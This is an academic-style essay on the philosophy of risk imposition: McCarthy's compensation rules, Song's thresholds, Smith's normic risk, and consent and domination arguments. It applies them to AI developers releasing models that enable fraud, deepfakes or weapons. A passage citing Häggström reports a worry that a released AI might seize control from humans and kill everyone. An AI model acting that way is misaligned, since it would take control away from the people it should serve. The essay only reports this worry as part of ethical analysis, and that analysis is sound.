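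McCarthy thinks the Natural Lottery Rule should govern most risks because it is much easier to follow. With a 1-in-10,000 risk, direct payment would require ten thousand times as many payments in the long run. It would also require identifying everyone at risk and working out the probability in each case, while the Natural Lottery Rule requires knowing only who harmed whom. McCarthy's dissertation, *Morality and Risk* (1995), had already held that many risky acts are permissible but give the person who does them a duty to compensate. McCarthy's *Liability and Risk* (1996) makes the imposition of risk central to when someone is liable and for how much.

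If people had to guarantee full payment before doing anything risky, the paralysis problem would return, because few drivers or cooks could pay out of their own pockets for the worst accident they might cause. McCarthy avoids this by asking only that the infringer be subject to a rule under which victims *would* be fully compensated if he were certain to comply. Someone with no money can meet that condition, but the people he injures may find it little help, since he can't pay them.

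### Whether negligence law already works this way

In negligence law, a claimant normally has to show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused her loss. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend McCarthy's combination of the Risk Thesis and a duty to compensate as a moral basis for this practice. They claim that it fits the law well enough to serve as a standard for reform, not that it is the best reading of the law as it stands.

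The usual rules serve claimants badly when causes are hard to prove. In the American case *Summers v. Tice*, two people carelessly fired towards a third, and only one hit him. Each shooter's carelessness made it harder to prove that the other was to blame. Or suppose that someone carelessly exposes a large group to a chemical that raises each person's chance of cancer from 10% to 15%. About a third (5/15) of the cancers in the group will be due to the exposure, but no patient can show that hers is one of them. McCarthy's theory allows for a Risk Proportionality Rule in such cases, under which whoever imposed the risk pays each victim a share of her loss equal to the share of her total risk that they contributed.

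Suppose an experiment accidentally exposes Jones, a hospital visitor, to radiation that slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. No sum could compensate her for dying of it, but she might well have accepted a moderate payment for the risk beforehand. Handfield and Pisciotta think it may be fairest to pay her straight away, without waiting to see whether she gets cancer. This would be a change, because as far as they know, courts never drop the requirement of causation altogether.

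The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein objects that a theory based on risk can't explain why the law cares about carelessness, or why the claimant's actual loss fixes the damages. The Natural Lottery Rule answers the objection about damages. On carelessness, Handfield and Pisciotta say that a supporter of the theory can define imposing a risk as behaving carelessly, so that nobody imposes any risk when everyone takes proper care. They admit that this is something of a legal fiction. The Risk Thesis also loses much of what made it distinctive, since a careful man making toast would no longer infringe anyone's right. It is hard to see how McCarthy can keep the claim that every risk infringes a right and still fit negligence law neatly. Under the legal version of the theory, a developer that took every reasonable precaution would infringe no rights, whereas under the original it would infringe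 billions.

Spafford (2025) argues in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* that infringing a claim doesn't always create a duty to compensate. In one example, a computer glitch sends an email in which the account's owner appears to consent to something. The recipient reasonably acts on it and causes the owner a serious loss. The recipient has infringed the owner's claim, since the owner never consented, but it seems unfair to make someone so blameless bear the whole loss. If Spafford is right, the debt for the drug is weaker evidence that the man infringed a right, and McCarthy relied on that evidence. The example helps developers less, because the recipient had good reason to think there was no claim to infringe, while a developer about to release a powerful model usually knows that it will put some people at risk, even if it can't say whom.

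### Billions of slight infringements

Since the Risk Thesis gives nearly everyone alive a claim against the developer, McCarthy's view makes a release permissible or impermissible depending on how much good it does. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a release gives each of five billion non-users a one-in-ten-million chance of losing $2,000 to a fraud that would not otherwise have happened. The burden on each of them is

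$2,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $0.0002,

a fiftieth of a cent. If each burden had to be outweighed separately, a model that told one good joke would pass. Added together, the burdens come to $1 million and the expected number of victims is 500. The developer then needs a good that sufficiently outweighs $1 million, plus whatever distress the victims suffer. A widely used model might manage that quite easily. But if the harm were death instead of a lost $2,000, the same probabilities would mean 500 expected deaths, and the reasons for release would have to be extraordinarily strong.

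When a safer option exists, only the extra benefit of the riskier one counts in its favor. In the chemical case, a safe method of disposal was available, so the owner gained only the money he saved by dumping, and McCarthy judges the dumping by that gain. Many developers are in a similar position. If a company could offer its model through its own servers at less risk to others, then publishing the weights has to be justified by the extra good that openness does, such as letting outside researchers study the model. The company can't count everything useful that people do with the model, because they could have done most of it through the company's servers.

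McCarthy holds that people need not ask permission before imposing a risk if asking would be unduly onerous, as it would be for a developer. The exception makes sense, but it oddly weakens a developer's duty to ask as the number of people it endangers grows.

McCarthy suggests that an intended risk is harder to justify than one that is merely foreseen, and uses this to explain why firing a revolver with a million chambers is worse than a Sunday drive. Smith disputes the suggestion, but if McCarthy is right, a company that foresees some misuse of a general-purpose model needs less justification than someone who trains a model for fraud.

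### When victims cannot trace the harm or the developer cannot pay

The Natural Lottery Rule works only if people can find out who harmed whom, but someone who loses money to a cloned voice may never learn which model produced it. If one victim in fifty could prove whose model was used, and the developer paid those victims in full, the guarantee would be worth 2% of what McCarthy's theory requires. In the invented example, $20,000 would go to ten people and the other 490 would get nothing.

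Limited funds weaken the guarantee in another way. Imagine a developer with $1 billion and a release that carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected loss is

$100 billion × 1/10,000 = $10 million.

But the developer could never pay out more than $1 billion, so its promise to compensate has an expected value of at most

$1 billion × 1/10,000 = $100,000,

or 1% of the expected loss. A group of volunteers with no money could promise practically nothing. And where the harm is death, even unlimited funds wouldn't make the victim whole.

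Direct payment would avoid these problems in principle, since the developer could easily afford the $10 million before any disaster, but sending five billion people a fraction of a cent each is absurd. Risk Proportionality looks more workable for ordinary fraud. If a model raised everyone's risk of fraud from 10% to 15%, its developer could pay every victim a third of her loss. The total would be about right, but most of the recipients would have lost their money anyway, and the people the model harmed would recover only a third of their losses.

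Handfield and Pisciotta propose a Hybrid Rule that pools the payments. Suppose ten drivers each impose on every other driver a 5% risk of an injury that would cost $200 to compensate. Each driver becomes liable for $10 for each of the nine others, or $90 in all, but pays only if somebody is injured, and the injured person receives the full $200 from the pool. Developers could contribute to such a pool according to the expected harm of their releases, and victims wouldn't need to know which model had harmed them. But somebody would have to estimate those expected harms, and avoiding such estimates was one of the main attractions of the Natural Lottery Rule. The pool would also need to be very large, or to cover many unrelated risks, because a $10 million contribution would cover only 0.01% of a $100 billion disaster.

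Under McCarthy's theory, a developer who can't compensate people may still be allowed to release a model. A penniless man may take the drug that will save his life, even though his neighbour then bears the loss. But it would be wrong of him to take it for a small pleasure, relying on a promise of compensation he knew he couldn't keep. Likewise, if a developer can't pay compensation, the burden on non-users isn't reduced, and the good the release does has to outweigh the whole expected loss.

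## The view that only high risks infringe a right

A person can believe in a right against risk and still find it absurd that something as low-risk as making toast infringes it. The natural solution is to limit the right to high risks. Smith says a risk may count as high either because the harm is likely enough or because the harm would need little explanation if it happened. He rejects the usual threshold, which is based on probability, and defends one based on the need for explanation, which he calls normic risk. The same release can infringe the right under one threshold but not the other.

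### A threshold in probability

Under the Probabilistic High Risk Thesis, each person has a right that others not act in ways whose probability of harming that person exceeds a threshold, t. Only harm that results from the act counts. The man's neighbour could die in a fire even if the man never made toast, so the man imposes only the risk of a fire caused by his toast. Likewise, a developer imposes only the risk of fraud committed with its model, which is part of each person's total risk of being defrauded. The risk imposed can differ from marginal risk, which is the amount by which the release raises a person's total risk. If a fraudster uses the new model for a call he would otherwise have made with an older one, the loss results from the release, although the release hasn't raised anyone's total risk.

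Song (2015), in *Right Against High Risk Impositions*, argues that some risks are so unlikely to harm any given person that a right against them would be needlessly strict. Song also argues that setting a probability threshold, t, stops infringements from multiplying. Since people consider how serious a harm is as well as how likely it is, t presumably has to be lower for death than for a lost afternoon.

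Song's fuller theory, the Sophisticated High-risk Thesis, appeared in 2019 in *Rights Against High-Level Risk Impositions*. An act that imposes a high risk of harm infringes a right, and an act that imposes a low risk does not. A high-risk act may still be permissible if it meets the conditions of any one of three principles. Song (2017), in *High Risks, Rights and Permissibility*, gave them in the following form, which the 2019 article revises:

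- Consent Principle: a highly risky act is permissible when the person who bears the risk consents to it.
- Prevent Disaster Principle: it is permissible to impose a high risk of harm on others "if doing so is expected to prevent disasters".
- Reciprocity Principle: someone may expose other people to a high risk if they "are also allowed to impose the same risk" on her.

McCarthy requires a little more justification for every increase in risk, while Song requires none, as far as rights go, for risks below the threshold t. Suppose that t is a 1-in-500,000 chance of death, a figure Smith uses for the sake of argument. A release that gives someone a 1-in-499,999 chance of death must then be justified by consent, the prevention of a disaster, or reciprocity. A release that gives her a 1-in-500,001 chance, which is lower by only about eight in a trillion, needs no such justification as far as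 her rights go.

Laws contain many such lines, and regulators set numerical limits for some hazards, but a legal limit such as a speed limit only has to be useful, whereas a threshold in a theory of rights is supposed to explain why one person has a claim and another doesn't. Most rights also have no minimum of this kind. Taking a sheet of paper from a neighbour's desk infringes the neighbour's property right as surely as taking the desk does. Song's rule-utilitarian argument for the thesis offers a partial answer. It holds that rights against high risks are worth having because they create expectations and incentives that increase total social utility. If that is why people have the right, a slightly arbitrary threshold may be acceptable.

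But a threshold can only guide people who can tell whether a risk exceeds it. Steigleder (2012) points out in *Risk and Rights* that people often lack enough basis to determine probabilities with any precision, and he uses "risk" for those cases too. A developer may be unable to tell whether releasing its model gives a particular stranger a 1 in 1,000,000 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. If the threshold t is 1 in 500,000, the developer can't tell whether the release would infringe her right.

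The numbers of people involved create a more serious problem. If a release gives each of five billion non-users a chance of death just under the threshold, the expected number of deaths is just under

5,000,000,000 × 1/500,000 = 10,000.

On this view, the release infringes nobody's right against risk. This is McCarthy's objection from the pond and the river on a larger scale. A defender of the threshold can say that the release is wrong for a reason other than rights, but then that other reason would mostly explain what is wrong in the most important cases.

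The threshold works better where the risk falls unevenly. If a model for making sexual images gives most people almost no chance of becoming its victim but gives the girls at certain schools a one in a hundred chance, an average over the whole population would hide the girls' higher risk. The thesis applies the threshold to each person's risk separately, so it distinguishes the girls from everyone else.

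### Consent, disaster and reciprocity

Song's three principles matter only once somebody's risk is above the threshold. Consent then does little to help a developer, since non-users by definition have not agreed. It could cover volunteers who test a model, or a firm that lets researchers attack its network. It could not cover a village where 99 of the 100 residents accept the risk, because the developer cannot publish the weights without also exposing the remaining resident.

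Most of what people do with a language model, such as drafting letters or writing software, prevents no disaster, however valuable it is in total. McCarthy would let a sufficiently great good of almost any kind justify an infringement. Under Song's principle, as stated in 2017, fewer kinds of good would. Song is therefore more lenient than McCarthy about risks below the threshold and stricter about those above it, which helps explain why the theory doesn't make rights easy to override.

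A developer might have a case for releasing a model that found flaws in hospital software before attackers did. But the same model would help the attackers, and the developer could perhaps prevent the disaster by offering the model to hospitals through its own servers. The principle's 2017 wording doesn't require that there be no safer way, and it surely should. The word "expected" also needs a fairly strict reading, because otherwise any developer could justify a release by citing a disease that artificial intelligence may one day cure.

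Reciprocity looks more promising for developers, because the principle depends only on what others are "allowed" to do. If "allowed" means legally allowed, nearly every developer satisfies the principle where no law forbids publishing weights, since a payments clerk is as free to publish them as a large company. But the residents of a town whose laws let everyone play Russian roulette on sleeping neighbours would satisfy it too. If "allowed" means morally allowed, the principle is circular, because whether the clerk may impose the risk is the same question as whether the company may.

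The principle therefore seems to need a comparison of the risks people impose on one another. Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) proposed one for accident law, the "paradigm of reciprocity", which compares how much risk the parties to a lawsuit impose on each other. Two motorists on the same road endanger each other about equally, but a pilot endangers the people in the village below far more than they endanger him. A developer is in the pilot's position, because the clerk imposes no comparable risk on the company. Its directors can also fall victim to a cloned voice, but that risk comes from their own release, not from the clerk. Two developers of similar models may satisfy the principle between themselves, but non-users still bear risks that they don't impose in return.

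Reciprocity may also be the wrong thing to look for. In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2014) concludes that there is no compelling moral rationale for it and that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and how the activity distributes its benefits. Slavny is writing about who should pay for unintentional harm, but the same considerations seem relevant to whether an act is permissible.

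They don't help the developer much. A family can agree on a password to use against cloned voices, and a cautious person can take her photographs offline, but neither can do anything about an attack on the local hospital. The developer could often have avoided much of the risk by hosting the model. The developer and the users get most of the benefits directly. Some benefits reach people who never use the model, such as a patient whose hospital uses it to read scans, but a patient whose hospital can't afford it bears the risk without that benefit.

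### One bullet among 100,000 revolvers

Smith's main objection to the probabilistic threshold comes from a variant of Russian roulette that Nozick and Thomson had already discussed. A has 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, and a single bullet in one chamber of one of them. He picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. B's chance of being shot is

1/100,000 × 1/6 = 1/600,000,

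which is below the threshold of 1 in 500,000. The thesis implies that A has not infringed B's right. Yet Smith finds the same signs of an infringement here as in ordinary Russian roulette, and is inclined to think that even severe punishment could still be fair.

Moving the threshold doesn't help, because no probability puts every game of Russian roulette on one side and making toast on the other. If the game uses a billion six-chamber revolvers and only one bullet, the chance of death is 1 in 6 billion, which may well be less than the chance that making toast kills a neighbour. McCarthy's Risk Thesis doesn't distinguish them either, because it counts both as infringements, so the difference has to be explained some other way.

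Nozick suggested that roulette has no value for society and is not a normal or important part of people's lives. Smith doubts that this could matter so much. If toasters were rare, using one would not become morally equivalent to roulette, and low-risk roulette would not be acceptable just because a society cherished it as a custom. New technologies are never a normal part of life at first, so the suggestion would also have the odd result of counting against the first company to release a kind of model, but only until enough others had done the same.

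Smith relies heavily on the reader's reaction to the pistol, which someone could distrust. Suppose that one use of the toaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing B. If B cared only about staying alive and had to choose, he should prefer one round of roulette with a billion revolvers to one use of the toaster. Although this doesn't make it permissible for A to fire, it suggests that B's safety is only part of what the right protects, and that some of what bothers people is the way A treats him.

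### Whether A's intention makes the difference

McCarthy would explain such reactions by the difference between intending a risk and only foreseeing it. On the account he has in mind, people intend a bad outcome if it is part of their reason for acting. The whole point of roulette seems to be to impose a risk of death, whereas a man making toast may foresee a risk but doesn't intend it. McCarthy can add this distinction to his theory without giving up the Risk Thesis. Whether an infringement is permissible would then depend on the burden, the good that results, and what the agent intends.

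Smith answers with two cases that swap the intentions. In the first, A's toaster is broken, and a third party offers him a slice of toast if he plays low-risk roulette on B. A agrees because he is hungry, though he has no wish to endanger B and may even regret it. Smith thinks this is hardly better than playing for the sake of the risk, and that it would still be permissible to use force against A. In the second case, A doesn't want toast and switches on his toaster only to impose a minute risk of death on his neighbour, B. His motive is ugly, but if B found out and knocked him unconscious, or just smashed the toaster, most people would soon sympathise with A.

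McCarthy's defender could say that the hungry man does intend the risk, because he uses it as a means to his toast. Smith is unsure about this, replying that in both cases A wants only toast and uses a means that he foresees will endanger B, so if the risk is intended in one case it must be in the other. But the cases seem to differ. A toaster would work just as well if it were perfectly safe, whereas the third party might withdraw the offer if the guns couldn't fire, in which case A is using the risk itself to get his toast. The malicious toast-maker is harder to explain away, because he has exactly the intention that was supposed to make roulette wrong, yet almost nobody thinks his act is nearly as wrong. Smith adds that a similar proposal by Holm, which appeals to the agent's reasons for acting, has trouble with the same two cases.

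The dispute matters for developers because few of them intend harm, and on McCarthy's view that counts in their favour. If Smith is right, being willing to endanger people for a trivial gain is almost as bad as wanting to endanger them, so a developer that publishes a dangerous model for a week of publicity can't defend itself by saying it meant no harm.

### Normic risk

Smith distinguishes roulette from toast by whether B's death would need a special explanation. In roulette it would not, because however many revolvers there are, the bullet had to be somewhere, and the chamber in line with the barrel was as normal a place for it as any. The death would be like a particular sequence of numbers winning the lottery, which is very unlikely but no more puzzling than any other draw. If B died because A made toast, there would need to be some explanation of how that happened. Perhaps the wiring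 was faulty, something flammable stood beside the toaster, and A slept through the alarm.

The normic account takes the risk of an outcome to depend on how abnormal it would be for the outcome to result from the act. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it calls for special explanation, in terms of factors additional to the act. Smith makes this more exact with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. He ranks them by normalcy. The most normal worlds have rank 0, the next most normal have rank 1, and so on. For a given act and a given person,

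abnormality of harm = rank of the most normal worlds in which the act harms the person − rank of the most normal worlds in which the act takes place.

The ranks in this example are invented. Playing roulette on a sleeper is strange, so suppose the most normal worlds in which A does it have rank 3. B dies in some of those worlds, so the abnormality of B's death is 3 − 3 = 0. Making toast is perfectly normal, so it has rank 0. If the most normal worlds in which making toast kills the neighbour have rank 7, the abnormality of that death is 7 − 0 = 7. The lower the abnormality, the higher the normic risk, and an abnormality of 0 is the highest possible risk.

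The Normic High Risk Thesis holds that people have a right that others not act in ways that make the abnormality of their being harmed fall below a threshold. If the threshold is 4, A infringes B's right by playing roulette but not by making toast. Adding revolvers doesn't change the result for roulette, because the abnormality of B's death stays at 0.

Smith concludes that probabilistic risk and normic risk each capture part of the ordinary idea of risk. He notes that people are inclined to say three things about the examples: doubling the number of revolvers halves the risk, low-risk roulette is always riskier than toast, and toast carries some risk. These can't all be true if "risk" has one meaning throughout, since enough doublings would make roulette less risky than toast. On his view, a game with 100,000 revolvers may be morally better than a game with one, though A infringes B's right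 in both.

It is less obvious why anyone should have a right against normic risk. Smith offers a tentative answer based on responsibility. If A's toast killed B, something else, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak, would have contributed to the death, and A would not be fully responsible. If low-risk roulette killed B, A would be fully responsible, however unlikely the death was. An act with low normic risk can do harm only through independent, interfering factors, and those reduce the agent's responsibility. Smith calls this argument speculative, and it leaves open, among other things, whether a stranger's crime counts as an interfering factor as faulty wiring does.

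### Why a group is only as exposed as its most exposed member

Small probabilities of separate harms can add up to a much larger probability that someone is harmed, as with the villagers who each had a 1% chance of losing their savings. Smith shows that normic risk cannot build up in this way. Suppose a release puts a group at high normic risk, meaning that there is a fairly normal world in which it harms some member. Call that member C. Since the release harms C in a fairly normal world, C is herself at high normic risk.

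The abnormality rank of harm to a group is the lowest rank among its members. If three people have ranks of 6, 2 and 5, the group's rank is 2. When everyone is equally exposed, a high normic risk to the group is also a high normic risk to each member. Distributed risk, where somebody will probably suffer although each person is fairly safe, has no normic counterpart.

This affects what Smith can say about McCarthy's river. If people downstream use the water and may swallow a harmful amount, each of them faces something like low-risk roulette. Dumping the chemical in the river then infringes a million rights, while dumping it in the pond infringes one. But suppose that a high fence and penalties for trespassing keep people away from the river. Anyone harmed must have climbed the fence and broken the law, which would need explaining. The normic risk to each person is therefore low, and so is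 the risk to all of them together. If the threshold isn't set too high, dumping in the river infringes no rights, and the thesis favours it over dumping in the pond.

Smith allows that the probabilities might not have changed, so there could still be a 64% chance that one of the million gets past the fence and comes to harm. Many people would say that the river must then still be the worse choice. He could avoid the result by requiring a greater degree of abnormality before an act counts as safe. But the more he required, the more everyday activities would infringe rights, and his thesis would eventually have all the problems of the Risk Thesis. He thinks that those who insist the river is always worse should look for a reason other than a right against risk.

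Expected harm is the obvious candidate. Smith denies that it alone determines which acts are better, because Russian roulette with enough revolvers would then be better than making toast. But someone could accept his proposed right against high normic risks and still think that large expected harms count against an act. Smith also mentions that people could have a second right, against high probabilistic risks. Neither right would cover the fenced river case, where each person's risk is low on both measures.

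### Putting every non-user at high risk

Suppose millions of people download a voice-cloning model, and some use it to defraud strangers, whom they call more or less at random. A woman in Leeds loses her savings to one of these calls. One might think that somebody was going to try this and had to call someone, so her loss needs no more explanation than the bullet's being in one chamber rather than another. If so, she was at high normic risk, and so was everyone else whose number the fraudster could have dialled. The developer has then infringed the rights of every non-user among them, perhaps billions of people, however small each one's chance of loss.

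McCarthy also counted billions of infringements, but his were so slight that a modest benefit could justify them. Smith's are harder to justify because he assumes that pleasure alone can never justify infringing a right, so releasing a model that merely amused its users would be impermissible. Releasing a model that did serious good might still be permissible, just as the man who takes a drug to save his life acts permissibly.

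The argument depends on the idea that fraud by one of the downloaders needs no special explanation, and the number of downloads can't establish this. Smith separates normalcy from frequency, and his result about groups applies to downloaders as much as to victims. If fraud by each of ten million downloaders would be abnormal, then fraud by at least one of them would be no more normal than fraud by the most likely culprit. Adding downloaders, like adding revolvers, does not by itself make harm more normal. The argument works only if there is at least one downloader whose misuse would be unsurprising.

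If a professional fraudster used a new model for a common kind of fraud, such as telephone fraud, that surely would need no special explanation, so the normic risk of such fraud may be high. But if someone used a model to make a biological weapon and released it in a city, people would want to know what had driven him to it and how he had obtained the materials, so the normic risk of a man-made epidemic may be low. This result is awkward because such an epidemic is the sort of harm that makes many people think some models should never be published.

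Much also depends on how one describes the developer's act. Smith acknowledges that different descriptions can give different risks, and says that a complete ethics of risk would need a more principled way to choose between them. The right description is fairly clear in his own examples, but not in the case of a release. If the act is "publishing a file", fraud requires an additional factor, a fraudster. If it is "publishing a voice-cloning tool in a world full of fraudsters", the description already includes the fraudster, and fraud needs little further explanation.

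Steigleder calls an event expectable if it is a known, normal and common consequence of certain circumstances or actions, so that its absence would need explanation. B's death in roulette is normal in Smith's sense but not expectable, because B's survival would need no explanation either. Nor is it expectable that the woman in Leeds will lose her savings. But it is expectable that somebody will be defrauded, because it would be very surprising if millions of people had the model for years and nobody ever used it for fraud. Expectability describes the developer's situation better than normic risk does, although Steigleder introduces the term only to distinguish risks from harms one can count on.

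### The comparison with selling cars

If the argument about the woman in Leeds shows that developers infringe people's rights, it may show the same about too many others. A large car company sells vehicles to millions of buyers, and some of them will drive drunk and kill a pedestrian. Surely at least one buyer's drunk driving would surprise nobody who knew him, and he could hit almost anyone walking near a road. By the same reasoning, the company infringes the rights of all those people, and so do the makers of kitchen knives and telephones. Selling cars might still be permissible because they do enough good, but Smith recommends his thesis partly because it avoids rampant, trivial infringements. If it can't avoid them here, it loses an important advantage over the Risk Thesis.

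Smith could reply that selling cars carries a low normic risk because a death on the road always calls for an explanation beyond the sale of the car, such as a drunk driver or failed brakes. But a bank looks for a similar explanation when it investigates a fraudulent call, so the same reply clears most developers of general-purpose models of infringing rights, even if one can expect thousands of people to die through misuse, provided that a wrongdoer's actions explain each death.

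If the thesis is applied this way, releasing a general-purpose model infringes the rights of every non-user exposed to the risk. That conclusion looks more like a refutation of this way of applying the thesis than a discovery about AI. A defender of the thesis must either treat at least some wrongdoing by strangers as abnormal or accept that car makers infringe everyone's rights.

For some other models the verdict looks right. If a developer trains an image model to undress women in photographs and publishes it, the misuse of a woman's picture needs no special explanation, because that is what the model is for. Such a model is like a car built to run people over. The women whose photographs its users can get are at high normic risk, and it hardly matters that each woman's pictures will probably not be misused.

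Safeguards matter in much the same way as the fence along the river. If a fraudster gets what he wants from a hosted model with good filters, we need an explanation of how he got past them. No such explanation is needed if he uses an open-weight model from which others have already stripped the safety training. The normic thesis therefore gives a developer a reason to prefer hosting even where the probability of harm would be the same. This reason weakens as getting past the filters becomes routine, because misuse of the hosted model is then no longer abnormal.

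Car makers also sell where there are driving tests, licences, compulsory insurance and traffic police. Reckless driving departs from the normal course of things largely because of these arrangements. In a country with no traffic law, where children could buy cars, a death on the road would be much less of a departure. The first developers to release a new kind of model are closer to car makers selling in that country. The comparison with car makers supports these developers only to the extent that similar rules already apply to their products.

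Steigleder offers a different way to distinguish AI developers from car makers. In his view, everyone has a right not to face risks of relevant harm without sufficient reasons, but also, within limits, a right to do things that put others at risk. He separates risks that it would be wrong to permit in general, because the people exposed would lose too much well-being, from risks that it would be wrong to prohibit in general, because agents would lose too much freedom. A ban on selling cars would restrict nearly everyone's movements, including those of most pedestrians. A ban on publishing the weights of one dangerous model, while its developer still offered it through its own servers, would take away much less freedom, mostly from outside researchers and people who need to run the model on their own machines.

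## The view that those exposed must have a say

McCarthy, Song and Smith disagree about which risks infringe a right, but each looks mainly at what an act might do to the person exposed, and only secondarily at whether anybody asked her. In Song's consent principle, for example, her agreement matters only once the risk is high. Other writers focus on who decides, and think a person can have a complaint about a risk because somebody else decided that she should bear it.

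### Asking the passengers

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5, with a taxi driver approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks his passenger, who is travelling with two close relatives, whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of a crash that kills all four of them. The passenger says no. The paper is dated 6 August 2025, one day before GPT-5 was released.

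Häggström's worry is that a released AI will seize control from humans and perhaps kill everyone. He sees three differences between the cases, and thinks each gives Altman more reason than the driver to hold back. First, nobody has a reliable figure for the risk of a new model. Second, much more is at stake, both in the good that GPT-5 might do and in the eight billion lives that might be lost. Third, the driver asks, whereas Altman has asked hardly anyone. GPT-5 did not kill everyone, but its release could still have wronged people, just as pointing the revolver at the sleeper wronged him even though it didn't go off.

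Jumping the bridge would be mad whether or not the driver asked, so the example doesn't show how much asking matters. In a later variant, Häggström says he would not object if the driver suggested a manoeuvre with a fatality risk of 10^−30. Presumably he also wouldn't mind if the driver went ahead without asking. So even for Häggström, whether one must ask depends partly on the size of the risk.

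The passengers are also in a better position than most of the people a model endangers, because they hailed the taxi and can refuse. Non-users are more like the crew of the ship waiting to pass under the bridge, who would be in danger if the car fell short but whom the driver never thinks to ask. Even if all the passengers agreed, they could not consent for the crew. Likewise, users who accept a developer's terms of service do not consent on behalf of non-users.

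A better reason for asking is that people differ greatly in how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of human extinction from AI, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter" and regards it as a matter of individual judgement. Häggström doesn't state his own limit, but he puts it far below the current risk, which he believes is in the double-digit percentages, though he grants that others may contest this. A developer that acts on its own limit therefore imposes it on everyone whose limit is lower, and the same would be true if the danger were fraud instead of extinction.

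### Why everyone cannot have a veto

The best-known rule requiring consent comes from medicine. After the Nazi experiments on prisoners, the Nuremberg Code made the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential" to research, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. A patient who understands a treatment can also refuse it for any reason.

A developer probably could not follow this rule. If a release exposed five billion non-users and one in a million refused, there would be 5,000 refusals, and any one of them would stop the release. Häggström concedes that giving each person a veto would in effect prohibit every project that affects many people, and would stop the technological progress that has created so much wealth. A weaker rule would let some people be affected without their agreement. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who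 thinks it would be wrong to call such a rule informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

Hansson also objects that informed consent lets people only accept or refuse a finished proposal, when they should be helping to work out the alternatives. Asveld (2006) makes a similar point in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* by comparing medicine with technology. Patients seldom question the aim of curing them. But people who opposed masts for third-generation mobile phones said that the masts served only luxury, since the existing network was good enough for messages. Their objection was to a choice made long before anyone picked a site for a mast. Asveld concludes that consent to technology needs a more extensive procedure than consent to treatment, but should give each individual less power to decide the outcome. For an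 AI model, such a procedure would have to cover more than whether to release it, since non-users may also care a great deal about whether the developer hosts the model or publishes the weights, and some may doubt that anyone should train it.

A developer might also rely on a kind of consent that doesn't involve asking. Writing about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, distinguishes explicit, implied and hypothetical consent and warns against a naive commitment to the explicit kind. Implied and hypothetical consent don't help a developer much, though. Someone who has never heard of a model has done nothing that could imply she accepts it. Hypothetical consent is what she would agree to if she understood the facts, and to work that out the developer has to judge whether the release is worth the risk to her. The size of the risk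 then matters again, and the developer is still deciding for her.

An emergency might also justify acting without consent. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, argue that the consent of states and their citizens to solar geoengineering can be overridden. A developer that made the same argument would have to identify an emergency, and it would be a poor judge of whether one existed.

Häggström thinks AI companies need democratically legitimate consent from the population at large, which would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who know the subject well. In August 2025 he wrote that none of this existed. He would want such consent even if nobody expected a catastrophe, because the companies' success would also transform the labour market and the rest of society.

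By Hansson's standard, a vote isn't informed consent, because the losing side is exposed anyway. It has to be justified on the grounds that the losers took part on equal terms and can try to reverse the decision next time. That justification works for a hosted model, but a later majority can't recall published weights. Elections are also national, while the people exposed live everywhere. Häggström wants strict regulation in the United States first and binding international agreements soon after. Until those agreements exist, a clerk in Nairobi would depend on how Americans voted.

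### Traps on paths nobody takes

*The Moral Significance of Risking* (Oberdiek, 2012) argues that exposing people to risk diminishes their autonomy. This would explain why it should matter to B that nobody asked him, even though he was asleep in front of the revolver and noticed no loss. Oberdiek relies on the philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom an autonomous person must have adequate options and be free from coercion and manipulation. If someone lays death traps on several paths near a woman's house, she has fewer safe walks than before, even if she never takes those paths or hears about the traps. Oberdiek says that a risk can in this way affect her "normative life" without affecting her body or her experience.

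The argument fits voice cloning rather well. A grandmother used to be able to trust a phone call if she recognised her grandson's voice. Once voice-cloning models are widely available, she can no longer safely do so, even if no fraudster ever rings her.

A reviewer in Jotwell objects that saying a risk "limits" someone's options is "to speak metaphorically twice over". A wall across a path stops people from walking there, but someone who steps over a trap without noticing it walks just as they would have without it. The sleeper is an even harder case for Oberdiek. He had no plans for the next few seconds, and once the hammer had fallen on an empty chamber, he could do everything he could have done before. Oberdiek can reply that for those seconds everything the sleeper might do with the rest of his life depended on which chamber came up. But Raz requires only an adequate range of options,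 and most people who lose one safe option among thousands still have that. So the argument from autonomy may also need some way to tell large risks from small ones.

### Living at someone else's discretion

In December 2018 *The New York Times* reported that people in Chandler, Arizona, had been slashing the tyres of Google's self-driving cars, throwing rocks at them and waving guns. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His mother said of the company, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." Google and other companies had moved their trials to Arizona from states such as California, where safety rules were stricter. They did not have to consult Arizona residents.

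Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, use this example to argue that imposing some risks is wrong because of the power that those imposing them have over those exposed. They borrow the idea of domination from republican political theory, which understands freedom as not living under anyone's unchecked power. Its standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. He is still not free, because the master could change his mind at any time and needn't answer to anyone. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the family in Chandler had a complaint of this sort, because their safety depended on a decision that the company could make as it pleased.

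Such cases have three features. The person imposing the risk has power over the person exposed, who usually lacks the same power in return. The person exposed is dependent, in that she would have to give up a lot to get out of the situation. And the power is arbitrary, because the people subject to it have no control over how it is used. Most non-users are in roughly this position with respect to a developer, since they impose no comparable risk on it and can do little to avoid the one it imposes on them. Maheshwari and Nyholm treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, and the degree in a developer's case depends on the law where it works.

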